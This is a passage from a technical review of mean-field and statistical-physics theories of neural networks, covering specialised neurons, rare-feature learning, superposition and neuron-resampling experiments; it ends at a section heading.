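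Alternatively, the first layer can stay random while $\sqrt{N_2/d}$ neurons specialise in the second layer. The cost is then $2\sqrt{N_2d}$, or 2,000 in the example, compared with about 1,400 for magnetization, but it does not depend on $N_1$. If the first layer also has 10,000 neurons, the cost of magnetization is about 6,500, so the specialised neurons should move to the second layer.

In experiments, the number of specialised neurons in the first layer initially grew as $(N_1/d)^{1/3}$ when that layer was widened, as predicted. With further widening, neurons in the second layer began to specialise on the hidden direction, and the first layer returned almost to its random distribution. The networks had only ten inputs and ten second-layer neurons, so the results support the predicted order of events more strongly than the exact exponents. The width of one layer can determine which layer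 contains the specialised neurons, even if the task stays the same.

Rubin and colleagues studied a single attention layer with a target that multiplies one coordinate of a word by two coordinates of another, summed over all pairs of words. They propose that a few heads each develop one unusually large entry in the matrix that sets their attention scores, while the others stay random. With H heads and a text of L words, each with d dimensions, the energy falls from $Ld^3$ without feature learning to $\sqrt{HLd^3}$. In experiments with different text lengths and 8 or 16 dimensions per word, the learning curves coincided when plotted against the number of examples divided by $\sqrt{Ld^3}$. The networks had only two heads, so the experiments confirm how many examples the networks need but not what share of a large set of heads would specialise.

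### When one neuron grows instead

The number of specialised erf neurons has to grow with the width because each can contribute only a limited amount. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit. If a single neuron responds to the feature with magnitude μ, its incoming weights cost $d\mu^2$. It then needs an outgoing weight of only 1/μ, which costs $N/\mu^2$ under standard scaling. The energy and its minimum are

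$$E=d\mu^2+\frac{N}{\mu^2},\qquad \mu=(N/d)^{1/4}$$

The minimum is $2\sqrt{Nd}$, the same as for many specialised neurons of ordinary magnitude, so this estimate does not favour either arrangement.

Rubin and colleagues studied a parity task in which the inputs were noisy versions of +1 and −1, and the network had to give the sign of the product of the first two. As the layer widened, the number of specialised ReLU neurons stayed finite and their magnitude grew as $(N/d)^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the layer's width and $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the magnitude would rise from about 3 in a layer of 10,000 neurons to 10 in a layer of a million.

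Mean-field scaling does not remove this problem. The penalty on the outgoing weights becomes $N^2/\mu^2$, so the best magnitude is proportional to $\sqrt N$. The ReLU outliers in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's classification networks grow at the same rate, and their explanation for those outliers may also explain why the tie here is broken in favour of a few large neurons. A neuron distribution can include the specialised neurons only if mean-field scaling is combined with a bounded activation function.

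### A different feature for every neuron

In these examples, the target has one or a few features while the layer grows wider. The number of features can also grow with the width. Each neuron may then carry its own feature and account for a vanishing share of the layer, while the population still has regular statistics.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using a teacher network with random weights and a Bayesian student of the same architecture. The width is proportional to the input dimension d and the number of examples to d², so the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Strictly speaking, no group of student neurons has the same role, because the teacher's neurons all have different incoming weights.

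With little data, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function and, for activations such as ReLU, the quadratic part, without any student neuron aligning with a teacher neuron. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the student's error does not depend on the details of the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Above a critical amount of data, individual student neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons, which is the specialisation transition. For the activation tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error stays constant in the universal phase and drops suddenly at the transition.

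Neurons with larger outgoing weights specialise first, because they affect the output more. In one test, the teacher's outgoing weights had two magnitudes, about 1.34 and 0.45. The theory predicted two transitions, one for each group, and simulations matched this prediction. If all the outgoing weights are equal, the neurons specialise together.

The theory describes the transitions with an order parameter Q(v), the average overlap between teacher and student neurons that have outgoing weight v. Q(v) is an average over neurons, but it does not mix specialised and unspecialised ones, because the outgoing weight determines when a neuron specialises. In networks with two hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues need a similar quantity for each layer. Their equations allow the second layer to specialise only if the first has, and they predict that learning in each layer starts with the weights that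 affect the output most.

Training may fail to find a specialised solution even when it is the best one. The simulations that matched the predicted errors started from the teacher's own weights. When the outgoing weights took only a few discrete values, both Monte Carlo sampling and Adam, a standard training algorithm, stalled if they started from random weights. Their error stayed near that of the unspecialised solution, or at twice that error for Adam with ReLU, and the time needed to improve on it grew exponentially with d. For outgoing weights drawn from a bell curve, the tests did not settle whether training is hard. The theory therefore gives the amount of data at which the specialised solution becomes the best one, but ordinary training may not find it with that much data.

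### An equation for each neuron

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give every feature its own order parameter. They consider a teacher with one hidden layer and sort its neurons by outgoing weight, $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$. If n is the number of examples, Δ the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε the student's remaining error, the signal-to-noise ratio of feature i is

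$$\lambda_i=\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

The remaining error acts as extra noise, because each neuron has to learn from labels that also contain everything the other neurons have not yet explained. The overlap $q_i$ between the student's version of the feature and the true one is the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

$$\lambda_i\,g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$$

where g(q) measures how similar the outputs of two neurons are if their weights have overlap q. For a purely cubic activation, g(q) = q³. The best overlap is then 0 until λ reaches about 1.46, where it jumps to about 0.65. As in the mean-field theory of modular addition, a distant solution becomes better than the one at zero, so the change is abrupt.

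At a given noise level and error, the student needs four times as many examples to learn a feature with half the outgoing weight. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features above the threshold the effective width. If the outgoing weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, quadrupling the number of examples roughly doubles the effective width, until the student has learned every feature.

The method also covers teachers in which all but a few outgoing weights are zero. A distribution over the teacher's neurons would give those few neurons zero probability in the limit, yet the equations predict the overlap of each one. The derivation removes one neuron from the network, treats everything else as noise, and requires that the resulting overlaps reproduce the assumed error. Mean-field theory applies the same reasoning to a typical neuron, but here each neuron keeps its own outgoing weight,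 so it need not be typical.

Nguyen and Barbier checked the equations against simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and the overlaps agreed closely. These simulations, too, started with the learnable neurons set to the teacher's values. They also trained students with Adam on 40,000 examples from a teacher of 100 neurons. Students narrower than the teacher had lower test errors than a full-width student, whose extra neurons fit noise. For students near the effective width, the error scaled as predicted, apart from a small gap that the weakest features may explain. The derivation is not rigorous, and it assumes Gaussian inputs, activations without a quadratic part, and a student given the teacher's outgoing weights.

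### Whether specialised neurons need a new theory

Vaintrob regards such neurons as a new phenomenon, different from those found in infinite-width limits. A circuit that depends on one neuron, or on a small group with no redundancy, violates an assumption behind the usual techniques. Vaintrob expects exact predictions to require a separate analysis, like the ones physicists use when a symmetry breaks.

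The calculations above largely agree with this, but they also show that the separate analysis can still be statistical. Theorists can predict how the number of specialised neurons grows, how large they become and which features they learn first, without following any particular neuron through training. Rubin and colleagues drop constant factors, so their formula predicts that a layer 100 times as wide has ten times as many specialised erf neurons, but it can't reliably distinguish a layer with seven of them from one with fifteen. Nguyen and Barbier also calculate the constants, but for a much more restricted class of targets.

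A large network learns many circuits at once, and they share a limited total of squared weights. Vaintrob conjectures that each circuit is therefore penalised more strongly than it would be alone, and that many circuits together under standard scaling might each behave as if they were under mean-field scaling. By the energy formula, if sharing multiplied the penalty on outgoing weights by 100 and left the penalty on incoming weights unchanged, the number of specialised neurons per feature would rise from $\sqrt{N/d}$ to $10\sqrt{N/d}$, making each circuit more redundant. If sharing raised both penalties by the same factor, the number would stay the same.

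## Features that are rare in the data

The few-neurons objection is about how many neurons carry a feature, and the rare-input objection is about how many inputs contain it. A feature can be rare in one sense and common in the other. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU network, only three of the 500 neurons coded for the classes, but every input activated one of the three. Conversely, a feature that occurs in one input in 100,000 is rare in the data, but if a tenth of the layer responds to it, it has a large peak in the neuron distribution.

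The mean-field equation uses the same loss that a finite network minimises, averaged over the same inputs, so taking the width to infinity doesn't remove any inputs. Rare features are at a disadvantage for a different reason, which also applies to finite networks.

### Learning time and frequency

In the mean-field equation, a neuron moves down the slope of its potential $\Psi=E[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,h(x;u)]$. Suppose the network already gives the right answer except when a certain feature is present, which happens on a fraction p of the inputs. The error is zero everywhere else, so

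$$\Psi(u;\rho)=p\;E\big[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,h(x;u)\;\big|\;\text{feature present}\big]$$

The force on every neuron is proportional to p, the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. So, other things being equal, a feature that occurs in 1 input in 100,000 takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one that occurs in 1 input in 100.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, solve the simplest case, a linear network with a separate channel for each feature. If $s_i$ is the strength with which the network passes on feature i, and $a_i$ is the correct strength, then

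$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=\lambda_i(a_i-s_i),\qquad s_i(t)=a_i\big(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\big)$$

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. The rate $\lambda_i$ is about a third of the feature's frequency, because a feature that is present takes a random value between 0 and 1, whose average square is one third. A feature with frequency 0.01 reaches half its strength at about t = 208, and one with frequency 0.00001 at about t = 208,000. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-a}$, the number of learned features grows as $t^{1/a}$. With a = 1.1, ten times as much training gives about eight times as many learned features.

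A penalty on the weights can exclude a rare feature permanently. Let each neuron multiply the feature's value by an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, and let the output s be the average of the products aw over the layer. The feature has the value 1 on a fraction p of the inputs, where the output should also be 1. If the penalty is $\kappa/2$ times the average of $a^2+w^2$, it is at least $\kappa s$, since $a^2+w^2\ge 2aw$. The network therefore minimises

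$$\tfrac12\,p\,(1-s)^2+\kappa s$$

The minimum is at $s=1-\kappa/p$ if $p>\kappa$, and at $s=0$ otherwise. With $\kappa=0.001$, the network learns a feature at 90 percent of its strength if it appears in one input in 100, and does not learn it at all if it appears in one in 10,000. The width does not appear in the calculation, so a narrow layer fails to learn the same features as an infinitely wide one.

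### What a fixed horizon leaves out

Most infinite-width theories fix the number of examples and the training time before taking the width to infinity, so they leave out any feature that needs more examples or longer training. With 50,000 training images, a feature that occurs in one image in 100,000 is missing from the training set about 61 percent of the time. A network trained on a set without the feature can't learn it, so a theory of that network correctly omits it. If the set does contain one such image, DMFT has kernel entries for it, as it does for every other training image.

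The omission becomes an error when people apply a theory with a short horizon to a network that trains for longer. The computing time for DMFT grows as the cube of the number of time steps, so extending the horizon a thousandfold takes a billion times the computation.

The mathematical guarantees are also weaker for rare features. *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (Das, Esser and colleagues, 2026) proves that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, stays within about $e^{CT^2}/\sqrt N$ of its mean-field limit up to time T. Learning a feature of frequency p takes a time of about 1/p, so the exponent becomes $C/p^2$, or 10,000C for p = 0.01. Simulations by Glasgow and colleagues suggest that real networks stay much closer to the limit than such bounds guarantee, but they did not test rare features in particular.

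A bound on the average loss only weakly constrains the error on rare inputs. If a finite network's loss is within 0.01 of the limit's, their squared errors on one input in 100,000 could still differ by 1,000. Vaintrob and Hänni's learnability theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees a small error only on average over all inputs.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that every trained network has an "implicit cutoff", the finest level of structure it resolves, set by its data, architecture and training. They argue that interpretability tools should match this cutoff. Mean-field theories should match it too, which for rare features means giving the theory the same examples and training time as the network.

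### Neurons that only an infinite layer has

An infinite-width theory can also predict that a network learns something it will not learn. Suppose that only neurons starting in a small region of weight space can learn a certain feature, and that a random neuron starts there with probability 0.00001. As in the ReLU-like case that Glasgow and colleagues describe, an infinite layer contains such neurons and a real one may not. The chance that a layer of 4,096 contains at least one is

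$$1-(1-0.00001)^{4096}\approx 0.04$$

About 96 of every 100 networks of that width therefore have no neuron that could learn the feature.

How much this matters depends on the activation function. With 1/N scaling, neurons that make up 0.001 percent of the layer must each contribute 100,000 to produce an output of 1. A ReLU neuron's contribution can grow exponentially, because its incoming and outgoing weights speed up each other's growth. Reaching 100,000 then takes only about 11.5 times as long as growing by a factor of e, so the infinite layer learns the feature fairly soon, but most finite layers never do. If the activation is at most 1, only the outgoing weight can make the contribution large. That weight grows at a limited rate, so reaching 100,000 takes a time of order 100,000. In much shorter training runs, the infinite layer doesn't learn the feature either, and the theory gives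 the right answer.

### Many features of unequal strength

Real data contain a great many features, and a network has to learn them with the same neurons. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analyse a case in which the number of features can grow with the size of the problem. The target is a sum of many terms, each depending on its own direction in a d-dimensional input space:

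$$f_*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{P}a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x)$$

The directions $v_j$ are perpendicular, the inputs are Gaussian, and the strengths $a_j$ decrease. Every input contains every feature, so a weak feature takes the place of a rare one. The comparison is reasonable because the force on a neuron is proportional to the feature's strength, as it was to p above.

The student is a two-layer network of m neurons that starts from very small weights and receives a fresh example at each step. Let q be the squared overlap between a neuron's direction and the direction of feature j. For an activation whose signal begins at the fourth order, q approximately follows

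$$\frac{dq}{dt}=8a_j\,q^2,\qquad q(t)=\frac{1}{1/q_0-8a_jt}$$

as long as it is small. The neuron aligns with the feature at about the time $1/(8a_jq_0)$, and almost all of the change comes at the end. If q starts at 0.001, it is still only 0.01 after 90 percent of the waiting time, and 0.1 after 99 percent.

The waiting time depends on the neuron best aligned with the feature, as well as on typical neurons. A random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with the feature. The best of 1,000 random neurons has about 11 times that, and the best of a million about 24 times. Making the layer a thousand times as wide therefore cuts the waiting time to a little less than half.

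The neurons hardly affect one another while their weights are small. Once one neuron has learned a feature, the corresponding part of the error disappears, so training no longer pushes the others toward that feature. Ren and colleagues prove that the network recovers the features one after another this way, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly assign features to neurons.

If the strengths fall as $a_j=j^{-\beta}$, the network learns the j-th feature at a time proportional to $j^{\beta}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 0.8, the hundredth feature takes about 40 times as long as the first and lowers the loss by about 1/1,600 as much. The loss falls as $t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}$, here $t^{-0.75}$. This curve looks smooth although it consists of many sudden steps. Someone watching only the loss, which is an average over data, would miss every late step, but each step appears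 in the neurons' overlaps as a jump from near 0 to near 1.

The student needs on the order of J log J neurons to learn the J strongest features, so that each feature has a well-placed neuron at the start. For 1,000 features this is about 7,000 neurons, before constant factors. A student with m neurons learns roughly the strongest m/log m features and leaves a loss of about $m^{1-2\beta}$. With β = 0.8, making the layer ten times as wide reduces the loss to about a quarter.

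Ren and colleagues simulated gradient descent with 2,048 input dimensions and 1,024 features. The theory predicts that with β = 0.8, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation falls as the inverse cube root of the computation. The measured decline was slightly steeper. The proof requires the number of features to be at most a small power of the input dimension d, so it covers many features but not more features than dimensions.

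### More features than neurons

The activations of a layer of N neurons are a point in an N-dimensional space, which has at most N mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies networks that represent more than N features by giving them overlapping directions, which it calls superposition. For superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) also requires that a decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Neurons that respond to several features, called polysemantic neurons, can occur without superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular directions also produces them.

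Two features can share one dimension. Let the hidden value be $x_1-x_2$, where both features are positive when present and usually zero. One ReLU unit outputs the positive part as an estimate of $x_1$, and another outputs the negative part, with its sign reversed, as an estimate of $x_2$. If each feature is present on 1 percent of the inputs, independently, the estimates are wrong only when both are present, on one input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the estimates become nearly perfect, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Because rare features seldom occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as easier to pack into superposition than common ones.

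The toy model of Elhage and colleagues works the same way with many features. Each feature has a direction $w_i$ in the hidden layer, and the network computes

$$h=\sum_i x_i\,w_i,\qquad y_i=\max(w_i\cdot h+b_i,\;0)$$

Every other feature j that is present adds $(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$ to the reading for feature i. Researchers call this contribution interference. A negative constant $b_i$ suppresses readings that consist only of small interference.

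When the task is fixed, features no longer need to share directions in the infinite-width limit. A layer of 1,000 neurons can represent 10,000 features only if they share directions, whereas a layer of a million neurons has 100 for each feature. Any finite number of features will have enough neurons once the layer is wide enough, and the limit describes only layers that wide. A limit that keeps the shortage of neurons must let the number of features grow with the width. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the relevant regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

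Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) take such a limit for the toy model in *Emergent phases of superposition*. The model has n features, of which $\bar E$ are present in an input on average, and a hidden layer of width m. They assume that the network represents one group of features with directions of equal length and does not represent the rest, and they approximate the interference on each reading as independent Gaussian noise. This is a mean-field approximation in which the population consists of features, rather than neurons as in the earlier theories.

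Their main example has n = 10,000 equally common features, with 50 present on average. If the width is 1,000, the interference on a typical reading has a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with an average value of 1 for a feature that is present. With a linear decoder, the squared error from interference would be about ten times the error from leaving the feature out. With the ReLU and a well-chosen constant $b_i$, the leading-order formula of Guo and colleagues gives about an eighth of the error from leaving the feature out, so it is worth representing every feature.

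In narrower layers, representing every feature does not pay. The trained networks gave some features directions of ordinary length and the others directions of almost zero length, although all the features were equally common and equally important. The fraction of represented features serves as the order parameter. It rises continuously with the width and reaches 1 at a critical width that grows as

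$$m^*\sim\bar E\,\log\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265, and the true value differs from it by a constant factor. Doubling the total number of features raises the right-hand side by 13 percent, while doubling the number of features active at once nearly doubles it. Experiments with different numbers of active features agreed with the formula.

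If the features differ in frequency, the rarest vanish first, for a reason that the interference makes clear. Suppose that the other features have random directions of length 1. The average squared interference on the reading for feature i is then about

$$\sum_j p_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\approx\;|w_i|^2\,\frac{\bar E}{m}$$

where the $p_j$ are the frequencies. This cost doesn't depend on how common feature i is, because the other features disturb its reading even when it is absent. The benefit of representing it is proportional to its frequency. A feature ten times rarer than another therefore brings a tenth of the benefit for the same interference, before the ReLU suppresses some of it.

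Guo and colleagues found that as the width grows, networks represent features roughly in order of frequency, and they represent the more common ones with longer vectors. Making the frequencies more unequal raises the critical width and lowers the loss. Below the critical width, rare features are missing from the trained network itself, and the statistical theory predicts that the rarest are lost first.

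Limited width can also change how quickly a network learns rare features. Chen and colleagues compressed 1,024 features into fewer dimensions with a fixed random map and trained the layer that operates on the compressed values. The network learned common and rare features in parallel, and the loss fell roughly as $1/t$ regardless of feature frequencies. Without compression, their theory predicts that the loss falls much more slowly, as $t^{-0.09}$, when feature frequencies fall as $i^{-1.1}$. They attribute the speed-up to the random map, which mixes the features so that all receive similar gradients, but they have not derived the $1/t$ law.

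The speed-up may depend on the task. In the example with the slow decline, the correct output is a copy of the input, so whatever the network learns from common features also helps with rare ones. A rare feature that the network must handle differently might benefit less. The compressed networks also end with a higher loss.

Another way to preserve a shortage is to take the layers on both sides of a bottleneck to infinite width while keeping the bottleneck fixed. Das and colleagues do this for autoencoders in which many neurons compress the input into one number and many others reconstruct the input from it. However wide the two layers become, all information about the input still has to pass through that number. One distribution describes the compressing neurons and another describes the reconstructing neurons, and each changes in response to the other. The paper's results concern how closely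 finite networks follow the limit, and do not predict which features survive the compression.

| Limit | What grows | What happens to rare or weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field limit with a fixed task | Neurons | The network learns them if training is long enough and any weight penalty is small enough |
| Ren and colleagues | Input dimensions, neurons and features | The network learns them last, or never if it is too narrow |
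| Guo and colleagues | Hidden width, active features and total features | Below the critical width, the network represents common features and drops rare ones |
| Das and colleagues | Neurons on both sides of a fixed bottleneck | The theory does not distinguish features by frequency |

Larger models are usually trained on more data, which contains more features, so the fixed-task limit does not describe models scaled up this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that superposition may help explain why the loss of language models falls steadily as they grow. In the limit of Guo and colleagues, the loss falls as 1/m once every feature has a direction.

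### Three features per neuron

The toy model stores features and reads them back, but circuits also compute with them. Shi and colleagues report that for certain families of Boolean tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the results than a layer needs to store them. Vaintrob studies a small example of such a computation in *A tale of three theories* (2026), a preliminary account of joint work.

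Each input has 3,072 coordinates, one per feature. Two or three of them equal 1 and the rest equal 0, plus a little Gaussian noise. The network has to remove the noise using one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, or one neuron for every three features. Under a plain squared error, a network that always outputs zero would do almost as well as one that removes the noise, since nearly every correct output is zero. Vaintrob therefore reweighted the loss, and chose the bounded activation function $\tanh^3$ to keep the theory simple.

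Every neuron has an incoming weight from each feature and an outgoing weight to it. Vaintrob plotted these pairs of weights as points, more than three million for the whole network. The incoming weights fell into three clusters, a large one around zero and two others near −1.5 and 1.5. Each feature therefore relies on a subset of the neurons, and each neuron serves many features. In a comparison network with more neurons than features, every neuron served at most one feature, and the weights took only five distinct values.

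The clusters do not determine which neurons serve which features. According to the simplified mean-field theory, almost any random assignment is close to optimal if each connection is switched on independently with a fixed probability and each neuron has one random sign for all its connections. To check this, Vaintrob compared the loss of random assignments with that of the learned one, and found that a random pattern explains the trained weights well.

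The pattern is random because no arrangement satisfies all the constraints, a situation physicists call frustration. The usual example is three magnetic atoms in a triangle. Each pair has lower energy if its atoms point in opposite directions, but at most two of the three pairs can do so at once. In the network, the 3,072 features would interfere least if their directions were all perpendicular, but 1,024 dimensions allow at most 1,024 perpendicular directions. Training reaches one of a vast number of nearly equivalent compromises. The remaining interference varies from weight to weight, so it spreads each cluster into a cloud even with unlimited training data.

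The theory predicts that these clusters are Gaussian. The central one looked roughly Gaussian, but the two outer ones had more structure and may each contain two kinds of weights. Vaintrob suggests that the theory misses some regularity and that the network is too small for the approximation to be accurate. In another version, with the GELU activation and a more standard loss, the clusters were coupled in pairs, so a theory of independent weight pairs no longer works, and one has to treat two weight pairs together.

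Random codes of this kind also appear outside Vaintrob's experiments. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a network trained to apply a ReLU to each of its inputs and finds a sparse random code over the neurons. Hänni and colleagues had proposed a similar code on theoretical grounds, but for Boolean operations.

A mean-field description of such a network gives the size of the weights and the number of neurons per feature, but finding the neurons that represent feature 1,700 still requires the actual weights.

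### Emergent regularization

Vaintrob conjectures that circuits sharing a network penalise one another's weights, and calls this effect emergent regularization. Here the penalty comes from interference, which adds $|w_i|^2\bar E/m$ to the loss for feature i. This term is a constant times the sum of the feature's squared weights, so it acts exactly like a weight penalty, although the loss contains no explicit one. In the denoising network, $\bar E/m$ is three times the frequency of each feature, because there are three features per neuron. A linear network that represented all the features would therefore lose more to interference than it gained, so the nonlinearity has to remove most of the interference.

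Emergent regularization could make a mean-field theory possible in a crowded network. Thousands of other features affect each feature. If their combined effect amounts to one penalty term, a theorist can solve for a single feature with that penalty, compute the penalty that the resulting population of features would produce, and require the two penalties to match.

A reader of Vaintrob and Greenspan's clover-leaf experiment questioned whether this could work. Training separate neurons against a fixed background seemed to require a large excess of neurons to fill out the whole distribution, and a network that relies on superposition has no spare neurons. The reader asked whether the method could be extended from neurons to features.

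Vaintrob replied that the neurons don't need to fill out the distribution. Although the distribution may have many dimensions, the output on any one input is a single average, and an average over N sampled neurons with a bounded activation is accurate to within about $\log N/\sqrt N$ on almost all inputs. This error is about 0.014 for a million neurons but a substantial 0.22 or so for 1,024, so Vaintrob conceded that a narrow network in superposition is not in the usual mean-field setting. In the denoising model, the theory instead treats the features as nearly independent systems coupled by an interference term, and the shortage of neurons heavily modifies the field acting on each one.

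This answers the question for one small model, for which Vaintrob has not published the full derivation. All of that model's features are equally common. Vaintrob lists features of different size and importance as a next step, and reports trying a few such cases without finding one that was clean in both theory and experiment. Guo and colleagues treat unequal frequencies, but only for a network that stores features and reads them back. A mean-field theory of a crowded network that computes with both common and rare features would have to combine the two approaches.

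## Image and language networks as samples from a distribution of neurons

In most of the networks discussed so far, a theorist chose the features in advance. Nobody can write down the neuron distribution for photographs or English text beforehand, but we can still test whether a trained network behaves like a sample from one. One test is to replace all its neurons with fresh draws and measure how much accuracy remains. Another is to train the same design at several widths and check whether the results converge as width increases. Interpretability researchers do a different experiment, disabling nearly all the neurons to find the few that a behaviour needs.

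### Redrawing every neuron

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, resampled the neurons of image classifiers. Each layer depends on the one below, and neurons take on different roles in each training run, so the second layer of one network does not work on top of the first layer of another. But wide networks have nearly the same kernels, so their activations differ mostly by a rotation. Guth and colleagues therefore assume that, after correcting for the rotation of the layer below, the neurons of each layer are independent draws from a distribution shared by all the trained networks.

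In their redrawing experiments this distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero, so a covariance matrix specifies it completely. They estimate the matrix for layer j from the trained weights:

$$C_j\approx\frac{1}{N_j}\,W_j^{\mathsf T}W_j$$

Row i of $W_j$ contains the incoming weights of neuron i, and $N_j$ is the layer's width. They draw a new first layer from the Gaussian with covariance $C_1$, run the training images through it, and compute the rotation $A_1$ that brings its activations closest to those of the trained network. The new weights of the second layer are then

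$$W_2^{\text{new}}=G_2\,\big(A_1^{\mathsf T}C_2A_1\big)^{1/2}$$

where the entries of $G_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. They continue in this way to the last hidden layer. For the final classifier, they either rotate the trained one to match or train a new one.

Guth and colleagues ran their main test on a scattering network with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Its spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training only changes how the network combines channels. The layers have 64 to 512 channels at the standard size, and they scaled all of them together. At the largest width, the trained network classified 92 percent of the test images correctly. The redrawn network reached 85 percent with the rotated classifier and 89 percent with a new one. Redrawing narrower networks lost more accuracy.

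Replacing every hidden neuron lowered accuracy from 92 percent to 85 percent, or to 89 percent with a new classifier. Most comparable methods with fixed features stay below 83 percent, although Guth and colleagues mention an untrained kernel that reaches 90. The accuracy alone is thus only moderate evidence that the covariances contain what the network learned. Further evidence comes from a smaller network, where they could restrict a layer's weights to about 30 directions, far fewer than its width of 128, without harming accuracy. Networks trained from different starts shared these directions after rotation.

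Guth and colleagues also found that, in a layer of 512 neurons, training stretched the weights along the learned directions but barely changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch would nearly recover each neuron's random initial weights. They conclude that in wide enough networks of this kind, the covariances carry the learned information, rather than the individual neurons.

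### What the Gaussian misses

In the multiplication example, a Gaussian with the same covariance as the neurons' weights preserves the information about which inputs matter but loses the four groups. Suppose the network receives 100 inputs and must output the product of the first two. In the four-group solution, every neuron's weights on those two inputs are 1 or −1, and its other incoming weights are zero. The covariance matrix has a 1 on the diagonal for each of the two relevant inputs and zeros everywhere else. Neurons drawn from the matching Gaussian still depend only on those two inputs, but their weights point in every direction of that plane instead of four. With new outgoing weights, such a layer can still compute the product.

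This loss matters on harder tasks. When Guth and colleagues repeated the analysis on scattering networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many more classes, the Gaussian was inadequate at the widths used in practice. They relate this to other researchers' observations that some neurons in ImageNet networks respond to recognisable things. The method also depends on the fixed wavelets, because standard convolutional networks learn filters that respond to edges of a particular angle, which a single Gaussian cannot produce. Guth and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians, which could give each group of neurons its own peak.

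These failures are evidence against a Gaussian distribution of neurons but not against neuron distributions in general, since the coding schemes that van Meegen and Sompolinsky calculated are not Gaussian either. The successes are also limited, because Guth and colleagues used only the Gaussian model to check whether the neurons are independent.

Later work has extended the analysis of the covariances. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, found that in many layers of another family of convolutional networks, the main directions of the weights look the same when the networks are trained on different sets of natural images. This would help explain why a network trained on one set adapts easily to another. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that describing trained weights requires a more general Gaussian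 than the simple one used at initialization. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) estimates weight covariances by averaging over training runs with thousands of different seeds. It finds that starting a new network with similar structure speeds up early training, although the advantage eventually disappears.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) ran a cruder test on a pretrained transformer, shuffling the individual weights within each layer before training it further. Shuffling keeps the distribution of weight values, yet on two tasks, one of them addition, much of the benefit of pretraining disappeared. This result is compatible with describing a layer by a distribution of neurons, because shuffling individual weights destroys the relations among each neuron's weights, which Guth and colleagues' covariances preserve.

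### Networks of different widths

If a layer is a large sample from a fixed distribution, making it wider should change little. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested DMFT on small tasks using CIFAR images. They later joined a larger study, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023), which trained image and language networks under a scaling equivalent to the mean-field one. Most runs used fresh data throughout training, and the study used the widest network to approximate an infinitely wide one.

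The width at which the loss curves stopped changing depended on the task. ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, needed about 128 channels for their curves to agree over a full pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images. On ImageNet, widths near 512 were close to consistent over four passes. Transformers making one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

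Networks with equal loss curves can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the scores that networks gave to the correct answer on individual test examples. As width grew, these scores approached those of the widest network, as did the kernels and the transformers' attention patterns. In eight ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m, the histogram of preactivations in the last block was Gaussian before training and clearly not Gaussian afterwards, but it had almost the same shape at different widths.

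The agreement weakened with longer training. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. The final training loss fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=C\,N^{-\beta}+D$$

very closely. The first correction to the mean-field limit predicts β = 1, but the measured exponents were significantly different from 1 and varied with the task. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's convolutional networks. In tests of why, the narrow networks' tangent kernels learned at about the same set of speeds, but a larger part of the task fell on the slow ones.

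Repeating the data caused larger differences. When networks trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the training loss did not settle at any width Vyas and colleagues tried, although the test loss did. With half the labels wrong, some averaged narrow networks outperformed averaged wide ones. In Montanari and Urbani's calculation, networks also leave the mean-field regime when they fit noisy labels for a long time.

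### Language models that agree on common words

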